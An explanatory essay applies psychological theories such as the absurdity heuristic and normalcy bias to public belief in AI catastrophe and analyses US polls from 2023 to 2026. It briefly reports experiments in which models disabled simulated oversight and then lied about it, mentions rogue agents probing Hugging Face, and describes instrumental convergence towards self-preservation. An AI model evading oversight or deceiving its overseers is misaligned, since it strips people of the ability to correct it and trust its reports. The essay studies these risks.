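# Why an unprecedented AI catastrophe may seem unbelievable: the absurdity heuristic, normalcy bias and the evidence on public opinion

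## What theories of neglect predict about a disaster with no precedent

Psychologists have several theories of why people ignore or underrate disasters that nobody alive has been through. Since at least 2008, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied these theories to the possibility that AI could kill or disempower much of humanity. They usually predict that the public will dismiss the danger because nothing like it has happened before and because it sounds like the plot of a film. Polls and experiments can test this prediction, but a fair test has to consider each theory separately, because the theories rely on different mechanisms, some of which lead to opposite predictions.

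An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by AI that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. Extinction is the extreme case. Disempowered people survive but no longer decide their own future. Surveys define the catastrophe differently. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An AI takeover that left everyone alive would count only in the 2023 survey. AI researchers often use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean extinction by this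 and others include the collapse of civilisation.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as the dangers that arise once people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Loss of control could lead to an AI catastrophe, but it need not, since the scenarios that researchers describe vary widely in severity. A catastrophe could also happen with humans fully in charge, for instance if a group used AI to design a pathogen and released it.

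No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because there are records of millions of houses over many years. Capable general-purpose AI has existed for only a few years, so the lack of catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. For extinction, the human record would show no cases however large the danger had been, because otherwise nobody would be here to read it. There is some laboratory evidence about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't give a yearly rate of disasters. Estimates of the odds therefore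 rest on arguments about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

### Heuristics and biases

Most people judging a risk don't know how often it occurs, even when the figures exist, so they estimate in other ways. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that swaps a hard question for an easier one. A bias is a pattern of errors that lean in one direction instead of scattering at random, and heuristics are a common source of bias. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the connection with eyesight in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works reasonably well because distant things look blurrier, but in haze it makes everything seem farther away than it is. Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics "quite useful" in general, so a person who uses one has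 not necessarily made a mistake.

The availability and representativeness heuristics matter most here. People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely an event is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Someone estimating how common heart attacks are in middle age may think of acquaintances who have had one, so the estimate will depend on whom they know. People who use the representativeness heuristic judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles the typical member. Tversky and Kahneman described a man called Steve, who is shy, tidy and fond of detail. People who go by resemblance will call him a librarian, although there are many more farmers than librarians.

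The availability heuristic is the simplest reason to expect people to neglect the risk of AI catastrophe. If people judge risks by the examples they remember, they will give a low estimate to an event that has none. The evidence for this comes from much smaller disasters. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cited research on flood plains, where people refuse to buy even heavily subsidised insurance and seem to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for a similar reason, since humanity has never experienced an extinction event. The nearest candidate, the Toba supereruption of about 73,000 BCE, may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it predates writing and nobody remembers it.

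Findings about how people judge floods may not apply to extinction. People on a flood plain underrate a larger version of something they have already seen. Most people have seen no small version of an AI catastrophe, only films about one. The cognitive scientists Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, pointed out that availability can therefore push either way. A person who has just watched killer robots destroy the world may find AI more dangerous, while the lack of any remembered extinction may make the risk seem smaller. Their literature review proposes experiments to test whether the biases affect judgments about AI as expected.

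### The other mechanisms

The absurdity heuristic is judging a claim improbable because it sounds strange, without weighing the evidence for it. It resembles representativeness in reverse. A future in which machines overpower humanity feels false because it is unlike ordinary events. Yet many correct forecasts sounded strange at first.

People associate AI catastrophe with science-fiction films and novels. This could discredit the risk, because a listener who thinks of *The Terminator* may treat the warning as entertainment. It could also make the risk familiar and easy to picture.

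Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down a warning and to expect life to go on as before. An office worker shows a mild form of it by assuming a fire alarm is a drill and finishing an email. People can show this bias without finding the warning absurd, and may even accept that it is true and still change nothing.

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place and likelihood, and in whom it affects. People feel little reason to act today on a disaster that seems to belong to another century or to other people.

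A risk is abstract when it gives people nothing definite to picture. "Loss of control" specifies no place, victim or weapon, whereas a cloned voice on the phone asking for money is easy to imagine. Detail can make a story more believable even when it should make it less so. In an experiment from the early 1980s that Yudkowsky recounts, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion gave them a story to picture, but two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

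Dread and the unknown come from the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities and look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. Dread covers fear, uncontrollability, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential, while the unknown covers newness, invisibility, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding. In this research, people tend to see a hazard that scores high on both, and above all on dread, as riskier than its record of deaths would suggest.

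The table sets out what each mechanism would lead one to expect, with a result that would tell against it.

| Mechanism | If it shapes opinion, people will | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No-precedent discount | rate AI catastrophe well below disasters they remember, and become much more worried after a first serious AI accident | People rate AI catastrophe as likely as disasters with many past cases |
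| Absurdity heuristic | dismiss the idea on first hearing, put its probability near zero and give its strangeness as the reason | Most people accept the possibility, and those who reject it argue from what AI can do or how people can restrain it |
| Science-fiction association | believe less after a reminder of films (if films discredit the risk) or more (if films make it familiar) | Reminders of films leave belief where it was |
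| Normalcy bias | play the warning down, or accept it and keep the same plans, votes and habits | People who hear a warning take it at face value and act on it |
| Psychological distance | place the catastrophe far in the future, see more danger for humanity than for themselves, and worry more when the date moves closer | Concern stays the same whether the danger is near or far |
| Abstractness | worry more about scams or job losses than about loss of control, and worry more once they have a concrete scenario | A concrete scenario adds nothing, or the abstract risk worries people just as much |
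| Dread and the unknown | rate AI as frightening, new and hard to control, see a high risk and want strict rules | People rate AI as familiar and manageable, or give it high ratings on these qualities and still see little risk |

These predictions conflict. The absurdity heuristic suggests that people will dismiss the risk. The psychometric paradigm suggests that they will fear it strongly, because AI is new, hard for outsiders to understand, possibly uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone. Someone who accepts both can explain any poll after the fact, by attributing low concern to the absurdity heuristic and high concern to dread. Testing either explanation is useful only if some result would count against it, so the table's right-hand column lists such results.

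Both could be partly right, since they bear on different questions. People filling in a psychometric questionnaire rate a hazard's qualities, which they can do without believing the disaster will happen. Someone could rate a machine takeover as uncontrollable and deadly and still think the idea is nonsense. So asking whether an AI catastrophe could happen tests the absurdity heuristic better than asking how frightening it would be.

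Some findings do little to show which mechanism is at work. If people ranked AI catastrophe near the bottom of a list of national problems, the absurdity heuristic, normalcy bias, psychological distance and abstractness would explain the ranking equally well. The public might also have considered the risk and judged food prices more pressing. Asking whether people believe in the risk narrows the explanations, because the absurdity heuristic requires disbelief, while psychological distance and abstractness can weaken the urge to act without reducing belief.

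### Why the level of concern cannot show a bias

Low public concern in a poll is evidence of neglect only if it falls below the correct level of concern, and experts do not agree on what that level is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the estimates of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%, so members of the public who answer anywhere in that range can find AI researchers who roughly agree with them.

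Experts who are unworried about AI may be biased too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found that 43% thought others generally overstate catastrophic risks, although 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. The least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals like self-preservation whatever their final aims. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That is possible, but the one correlation Field reports for instrumental convergence is weak (−0.23), and the same pattern would appear if people read the literature because they already worry about AI. Only about 10% of those invited replied.

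A researcher can detect a bias without knowing the right answer by changing something that should, or should not, affect people's estimates and then comparing them. Tversky and Kahneman did this with personality sketches. They told some participants that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high for participants who heard the first mix, since (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.44. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same estimates, which exposed the error. Researchers can test judgments about AI in the same way, by giving two groups the same argument for AI catastrophe, one in sober language and one in the vocabulary of science fiction. If the groups' estimates differ reliably, the wording caused the difference.

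## The absurdity heuristic: dismissing a claim because it sounds strange

If science-fiction wording did lower people's estimates, the most likely cause would be the absurdity heuristic. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), which conjectures that the further an event departs from what people consider typical, the less probable it seems to them. Yudkowsky's examples include an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward and machines thinking.

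Suppose a woman hears for the first time that AI might one day kill everyone. The claim doesn't resemble anything she knows about computers, which is mostly spreadsheets, frozen screens and a chatbot that gets recipes wrong, or about disasters, which is floods and wars. It therefore feels silly, and she gives it a very low probability, perhaps zero, before she has heard a single argument. If somebody then offers her one, she will probably hold it to a high standard because she has already rejected the claim. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risks cites the psychologist Gilovich's point that people ask whether the evidence allows them to accept a conclusion they like, but whether it compels them to accept one they dislike.

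Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when a plan depends on it or when it seems like cheating. A man who reports seeing a little blue man in the street seems merely odd, but he becomes alarming if he plans to jump off a cliff because a little blue man will catch him. Warnings about AI often come with a request for laws, money or a halt to research, so listeners may react to them as they would to the man's plan to jump.

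### Incredulity and availability

The absurdity heuristic can look like an argument from incredulity, in which a person tries to think how something could happen, fails, and concludes that it can't. Someone who rejects the idea of an AI catastrophe because she can't see how a program on a server could kill anybody is reasoning this way, and a good enough account of the steps ought to change her mind. A person relying on the absurdity heuristic can follow every step and still dismiss the conclusion because it sounds ridiculous.

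The availability heuristic depends on memory, and Yudkowsky didn't always distinguish it from the absurdity heuristic. In another short essay, *Availability* (2007), Yudkowsky derived an "absurdity bias" from recall, arguing that people give events that never happened a probability of zero because they can't remember them. But an event can be hard to recall without seeming strange. Hardly anyone can remember a flood on a river that last burst its banks eighty years ago, yet few people would find the idea of one ridiculous. Robot uprisings come to mind easily because of films, but they still strike many people as silly. The availability heuristic can therefore make an AI catastrophe seem more likely while the absurdity heuristic makes it seem less likely, so AI catastrophe is a better test of the absurdity heuristic than floods are.

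### Has calling things absurd predicted badly?

Yudkowsky accepted that the heuristic usually works, since very few objects fall upward. It fails with helium balloons, where a calculation from the laws of physics should override the feeling that the result is silly. It also fails when people use it to dismiss solid statistics, or apply it over periods in which ordinary life changes. In 1913 Lee de Forest was accused of fraud while selling shares in a radio company, partly for the "absurd" claim that a human voice would cross the Atlantic within a few years. According to the summary of Yudkowsky's follow-up post in *[SEQ RERUN] Why is the Future So Absurd?*, such changes keep surprising people because hindsight makes past upheavals look like natural steps towards the present, and because people struggle to imagine changes larger than any they have met.

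Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that over the last few centuries the heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than spreading belief evenly over the possible outcomes, which amounts to admitting ignorance. One reader objected in the comments that the sample selects itself, because Yudkowsky had looked at things that seemed absurd and then happened, and left out the many absurd-sounding predictions that failed. *Denying the possible*, a review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) of how people judge what can happen, mentions the alchemists who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold and the inventors who worked on perpetual motion machines.

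A scoring rule shows how often absurd-sounding predictions must come true for dismissing them to do worse than admitting ignorance. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. Someone who answers "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question gives 50% and scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 every time. Someone who gives each absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance scores about −0.01 when it fails and −4.61 when it comes true. If a fraction *f* of these predictions come true, her average is −4.61*f* − 0.01(1 − *f*), which drops below −0.69 once *f* passes roughly 15%, or about one in seven. Nobody seems to have counted how many do come true, but one in seven looks high, because the count would have to include every proposed perpetual motion machine.

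With logarithmic scoring, though, a single surprise gives someone who answered zero a score of minus infinity, because that is the logarithm of zero. So it matters a lot whether people treat strangeness as a reason to lower their estimate or as proof that the event can't happen. Yudkowsky's case is strong against treating strangeness as proof, but weak against lowering the estimate.

### Evidence that the heuristic exists

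Nobody appears to have run an experiment that isolates the absurdity heuristic. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and in 2025 Roy-Stang and Davies were still proposing studies to create one. They also pointed out that researchers have named more than 200 behavioural biases, some of which are the same bias under different names. The absurdity heuristic therefore needs evidence of its own, but for now most of its support comes from evidence for representativeness and availability.

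The nearest research concerns how people decide whether an event is possible. In *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, Goulding and Friedman (2021) asked American adults about 80 events, from wearing a baseball cap to eating lightning for dinner. After exclusions, 56 people rated whether each event could ever happen, and another 64 rated whether they had heard of it, or anything like it, happening. The average ratings from the two groups correlated at 0.92. Part of that correlation was inevitable, since people can hardly have heard of anything like the plainly impossible events. But among the 18 events that people found neither impossible nor familiar, the correlation was still 0.61, so events more like known ones tended to seem more possible. Goulding and Friedman called this preliminary. The study compared averages across people and did not try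 to change anyone's judgments.

Most four- to six-year-olds deny that a person could own a pet zebra, but they become more willing to accept it after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. In another experiment that Goulding and colleagues review, explaining how juicers work did not persuade children that a person could drink cauliflower juice when the example was apples, but it did when the example was pickles, which are also an odd thing to juice. If adults judge AI catastrophe in the same way, hearing about a smaller incident of the same kind would persuade them more than a lecture on how machines could escape control.

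Unlike children, adults readily accept that unusual things could happen, which counts against the view that the public will dismiss the risk out of hand. Many adults even accept the possibility of things nobody has ever done, such as a brain transplant. Forcing them to answer quickly doesn't make them more likely to call improbable events impossible, although it does have that effect with immoral acts. If people judged strange claims absurd before reflecting on them, hurried adults should have called more of the improbable events impossible. However, these studies mostly asked about quirky things, such as a person keeping a peacock, and people can accept that something is possible without thinking it likely or fearing it.

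Novelty alone can even make people overestimate a risk. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining the Future*, surveyed 4,525 Americans about COVID in 2020, before vaccines. On average, respondents guessed that 8.6% of those infected would die, while scientists estimated about 0.68%. Those who had been in hospital for something else in the past year guessed 11.8%, against 7.9% for everyone else. Bordalo and colleagues argue that people imagine a new danger using whatever similar experiences come to mind. COVID was new, but it resembled illnesses that everyone knew. The absurdity heuristic applies only to claims that are both new and unlike anything in the listener's experience.

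### When strangeness is fair evidence

The LessWrong forum's entry *absurdity heuristic* describes the heuristic as normally very useful "epistemic hygiene", since people hear far more strange claims than they could investigate and most are false. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends having mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but that argument assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Defending that assumption would require another, for instance that they aren't hiding some amazing construction technology. Every chain of reasons stops at something the reasoner finds too silly to argue about, and Alexander admits he has no great rule for where to stop.

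A made-up example shows when the heuristic is sensible. Suppose 1% of the strange claims a person hears are true, checking one properly takes $50 of her time, and ignoring a true one costs her $1,000 on average. Ignoring a claim then costs her $10 on average, which is less than the $50 it takes to check, so she should dismiss it. Now suppose the claims are just as strange and just as likely to be true, but ignoring a true one costs $1 million. Ignoring a claim then costs $10,000 on average, so she should check. In general, checking is worthwhile when the probability that a claim is true exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss that checking could prevent. That threshold is 5% for the $1,000 loss and 0.005% for the $1 million loss.

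Evidence can then raise or lower the 1% estimate. Suppose specialists publicly warn about 40% of the strange dangers that are real and 2% of those that aren't. A warning is then 20 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. If specialists instead warn about 20% of the unreal dangers, the odds only double, and the probability is about 2%. Someone who began at zero stays at zero in either case. Strangeness is therefore a reasonable ground for starting with a low probability, as long as the person remains open to evidence. How much a warning should change her estimate depends largely on how often specialists raise false alarms.

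Readers of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, debated how often such worries survive further study. One commenter supposed that study would reduce 99 out of 100 to a 1% risk and confirm the last as certain doom. The right estimate beforehand would then be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or roughly 2%. Another replied that one worry in ten might survive, which would raise the estimate to about 11%. Even after the sceptic's discount, both estimates are well above zero.

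### Ridicule and the bar for taking a risk seriously

The absurdity heuristic also has a social version, in which people avoid a claim because they expect others to laugh at it, whatever they think of it themselves. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) examines how public debate treats such claims. He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that cold weather could make them fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put it at about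 one in 100.

Seven people died on *Challenger*. For a risk to eight billion, Price suggested a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The comparison is crude, as Price said, and a rate per flight has no obvious counterpart for a technology that the world develops once. But even a fairly hardened sceptic's 2% estimate of the risk is 200,000 times that accident rate.

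Price mainly criticised a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Price took no side on how likely doom was, but argued that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out when scientists as prominent as the computer scientist Stuart Russell were worried. Wrongly ignoring such a danger does far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so those who want to set it aside carry the heavier burden of proof, much as the prosecution does in a criminal trial. The editorial explained the warnings by saying that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Alexander recommends offering such an explanation, since a person who dismisses a claim as absurd should be able to say why anyone is making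 it. The explanation would be stronger if everyone raising the alarm worked for those firms, but Price notes that many are academics.

One objection is that the *Challenger* engineers had hard evidence, whereas probabilities of AI doom are guesswork. Price answered that the engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people have to work with rough expert judgments whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anybody can demand anything by inventing a large enough disaster. Price granted the point but thought it irrelevant to AI, because experts' estimates are far from tiny. This reply works for people who roughly accept those estimates, but less well for someone whose own estimate is one in ten billion, who can say that the experts are wrong.

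*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that an estimate of a rare catastrophe should include the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed. If someone's reasoning puts the risk at one in ten billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, she also has to consider how likely the catastrophe would be if the reasoning failed. People tend to neglect this. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who gave odds of a million to one or more that they had answered a question correctly were right only 90% of the time.

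But Yudkowsky also worried that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions, and he had no solution to this. Price's rule is easiest to defend for deciding whether to investigate a danger, because investigation takes few resources compared with what could be lost. Halting a technology can mean giving up a great deal, so a low bar for doing that needs more support.

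None of this shows that ridicule silences people, though it plausibly could. A newspaper reader who learns that critics find talk of AI doom "closer to a religion than research", a phrase Price quotes from a 2023 *Washington Post* article, may expect to be seen the same way if she raises the subject. Scientists also have careers to protect. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) draws lessons for the culture of science from cold fusion, the disputed claim, made public in 1989, that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. If people expect to lose standing by taking up a question, those best placed to answer it may avoid it, and outsiders may wrongly conclude that these experts have looked into the claim and rejected it.

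Yudkowsky compared the general lack of alarm about existential risks to an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke seeped under the door of a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it. Only 10% of people reported it when they sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored the smoke. The usual explanation is that people look around to see whether anyone else is worried while trying to appear calm themselves, so everyone sees calm faces. Yudkowsky's suggestion that something similar happens across a whole society, over years, is a guess.

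### What the heuristic predicts

If people dismiss AI catastrophe as absurd, most of them should answer "no", not just "it's unlikely", when a survey asks whether AI could ever wipe out humanity. One expert in Field's survey thought the biggest danger was that people "rule out" catastrophe as impossible. If the heuristic only lowers people's estimates, most should instead say that catastrophe is possible but give it a low probability.

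If people dismiss an AI catastrophe as absurd, their probability estimates should cluster at zero, with a gap before the next most common answers. But someone who thinks the chance is one in 5,000 may also write zero because the form asks for whole numbers, so a survey needs to offer very small options before researchers can infer much from the zeros. Continuing to answer zero after hearing a good argument for the risk would be a sign of the heuristic.

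If the absurdity heuristic explains their disbelief, people who reject the risk should also call the idea ridiculous, or something out of a film, instead of saying that engineers would switch the system off or that current methods can't produce such a machine. Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, since people often don't know what has swayed them. In experiments on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, participants typically denied that the number had influenced them. The reasons people give for rejecting the AI risk would be stronger evidence if the same people also became more willing to believe in it when they heard the argument without its strange vocabulary.

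The social version predicts that people worry more than they say. They should therefore admit to more concern in an anonymous questionnaire than to an interviewer, and should underestimate how much other people worry.

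## How many people believe AI could end humanity

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to end the human race, and one in ten chose "impossible" from the listed answers. If most people rejected the idea as absurd, far more would have chosen it. American polls since then have not found a majority of disbelievers either.

It is harder to say how many people believe AI could end humanity, because pollsters have asked about it in different ways. Some ask how concerned people are, some how likely the disaster is, and some how much risk there is. A mother can be very concerned about her son cycling to school while thinking an accident unlikely, so people who are concerned about extinction don't necessarily expect it. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* complained that YouGov's usual wording mixes how probable people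 think extinction is with how bad they think it would be.

### The polls

YouGov's usual wording is still the most useful, because the company has barely changed it since 2023. YouGov asks how concerned people are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

Earlier questions in that poll could have raised the figure. YouGov had just asked the same people about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development, and the pause question quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 people, later the same month. It first asked about the end of humanity in general, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and left the pause question until afterwards. It did not ask people how concerned they were about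 extinction by AI if they had already called it impossible. The result was again 46%, so the earlier questions had not created the worry.

YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a site for marketers, reported the result from the end of 2024, and YouGov published two more from 2025. YouGov (2026) has the latest full set of answers, from a survey conducted just before and after 1 April.

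Other pollsters have used their own wording. In October 2025 YouGov and Yahoo asked people how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity", and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* gives the results. In September 2026 the London firm Public First asked Americans, for the news site Politico, how much risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of the answers, and a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), gives the rest. Later that month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how concerned Americans were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

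| Question | Pollster and dates | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| Same, after a screening question | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 18% very, 28% somewhat (10% had said "impossible") |
| Same, no screening | YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 18% very, 25% somewhat, 24% not very, 23% not at all, 11% not sure |
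| Same | YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% very or somewhat |
| Same | YouGov, March 2025 | US adults | 37% very or somewhat |
| Same | YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 16% very, 27% somewhat |
| Same | YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 18% very, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all, 18% not sure |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
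| Likelihood that AI will end the human race | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 44% at least somewhat likely, 10% impossible |
| Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | YouGov and Yahoo, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% small, 7% none |

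Quinnipiac found far more concern in September 2026 (73%) than YouGov did in April (45%), but the polls asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that worry rose sharply over the summer. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, which is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, which YouGov asked about, and the words "could potentially" weakened it further. The answer options matter too, since 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding people who were unsure, YouGov's concerned share would be 54%.

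Respondents to the October 2025 poll, which had a margin of error of 3.1 points (YouGov 2025), may also have used "likely" loosely. In that poll, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely never to surpass human intelligence. The last two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. The two are compatible, since a system could escape control without being more intelligent than people, but reconciling them takes some thought. In a poll of registered voters about seven months later, only 27% called extinction from AI likely (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

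News reports slightly overstated the Politico result, saying that "about two-thirds" of Americans saw at least a moderate risk when the three answers in that range add up to 63%. Another 22% saw a small risk or none, and about 15% didn't answer. "Moderate" also doesn't correspond to a specific probability, since 5% may seem moderate to one person and alarming to another.

Several recent polls concern harms that stop short of extinction. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans, and half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Respondents could agree with that and still expect the safeguards to work. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried in September 2026 that AI models would act on their own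 to harm people, which might mean a few deaths or billions. Both results suggest that people take the idea of dangerous AI seriously, but neither shows how many believe it could cause extinction.

### The warnings of September 2026

Several of these polls came just after unusually blunt warnings from inside the AI industry. In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports the researcher's claim that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Sputnik reported that two Anthropic employees working on AI development put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%.

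Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay that called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and dismissed talk of existential risk.

The essay was in the news on 12 September, and Public First began its poll for Politico the next day. CBS News published its poll results on 18 September, and Quinnipiac on 30 September. Respondents had therefore just had a chance to hear the people who build AI warn that it might kill everyone. The message differed from the one that *Nature* and other critics objected to in 2023, when they could more easily present such warnings as publicity. Chief executives seeking publicity for a product do not usually ask for permission to release it more slowly,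 though a cynic might answer that the leading companies would gain the most from a pause that preserved their lead.

Public First asked about this suspicion. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity really believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, including 45% who had none. These results are compatible, because a person may reasonably think that company bosses are sincere about the danger and still not want them in charge of it.

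That month's news also included an AI incident, which makes it harder to say what the respondents were reacting to. On the day The Express Tribune covered the Politico poll, it also ran a story about "rogue agents" from OpenAI that had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for weaknesses. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Somebody who became worried in September might have believed Amodei, or might have heard that something had already gone wrong. The difference matters because, under the no-precedent discount, an actual incident should change people's minds more than an argument would.

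### Did opinion move?

Polls can show whether opinion changed only if they repeat a question in the same words, and few do. Concern on YouGov's extinction question had already fallen and then risen before September 2026. It was 46% in April 2023, 36% at the end of 2024, 43% in June 2025 and 45% in April 2026. The nine-point rise since the end of 2024 is larger than sampling error would explain, because each poll has a margin of error of about four points and the difference between two polls has a margin of five to six points.

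The concerned share in April 2026 was therefore almost the same as three years earlier, even though AI had become far more capable. One guess is that concern follows the news. The first YouGov poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and concern was lowest well over a year after the letter. This would fit the availability heuristic, but YouGov didn't test it, and the recovery in 2025 could have many causes.

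The change is clearer among people who aren't worried. In November 2023, 23% were not at all concerned that AI would end the human race. By April 2026 this had fallen to 16%, while those who were not sure had risen from 11% to 18%. Some firm doubters seem to have become undecided, though the people who left the first group may not be the ones who joined the second. The change in how YouGov asked the question may also have made more people hesitate, because it was asked on its own in 2023 but near the end of a long survey about AI in 2026.

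YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers of liberals and conservatives in 2023 and September 2026. The concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. This comparison doesn't show how opinion changed after April 2026, but it allows a rough estimate of the national figure in September. If a quarter of Americans are liberals, a third are conservatives, and nobody else changed their mind, the national figure would have risen by 0.25 × 19 − 0.33 × 1, or about four points, since 2023. That would put it between 47% and 50%, a little above the 45% of April 2026 and within the margin of error at the lower end. If moderates also became more worried, the true figure was higher.

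Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked a milder question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in the spring of 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) to 53% in September 2026. But Quinnipiac said the September result had changed little since March 2026, so most of that rise came before the warnings. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a poll on 18–21 September, describes worry as growing fast.

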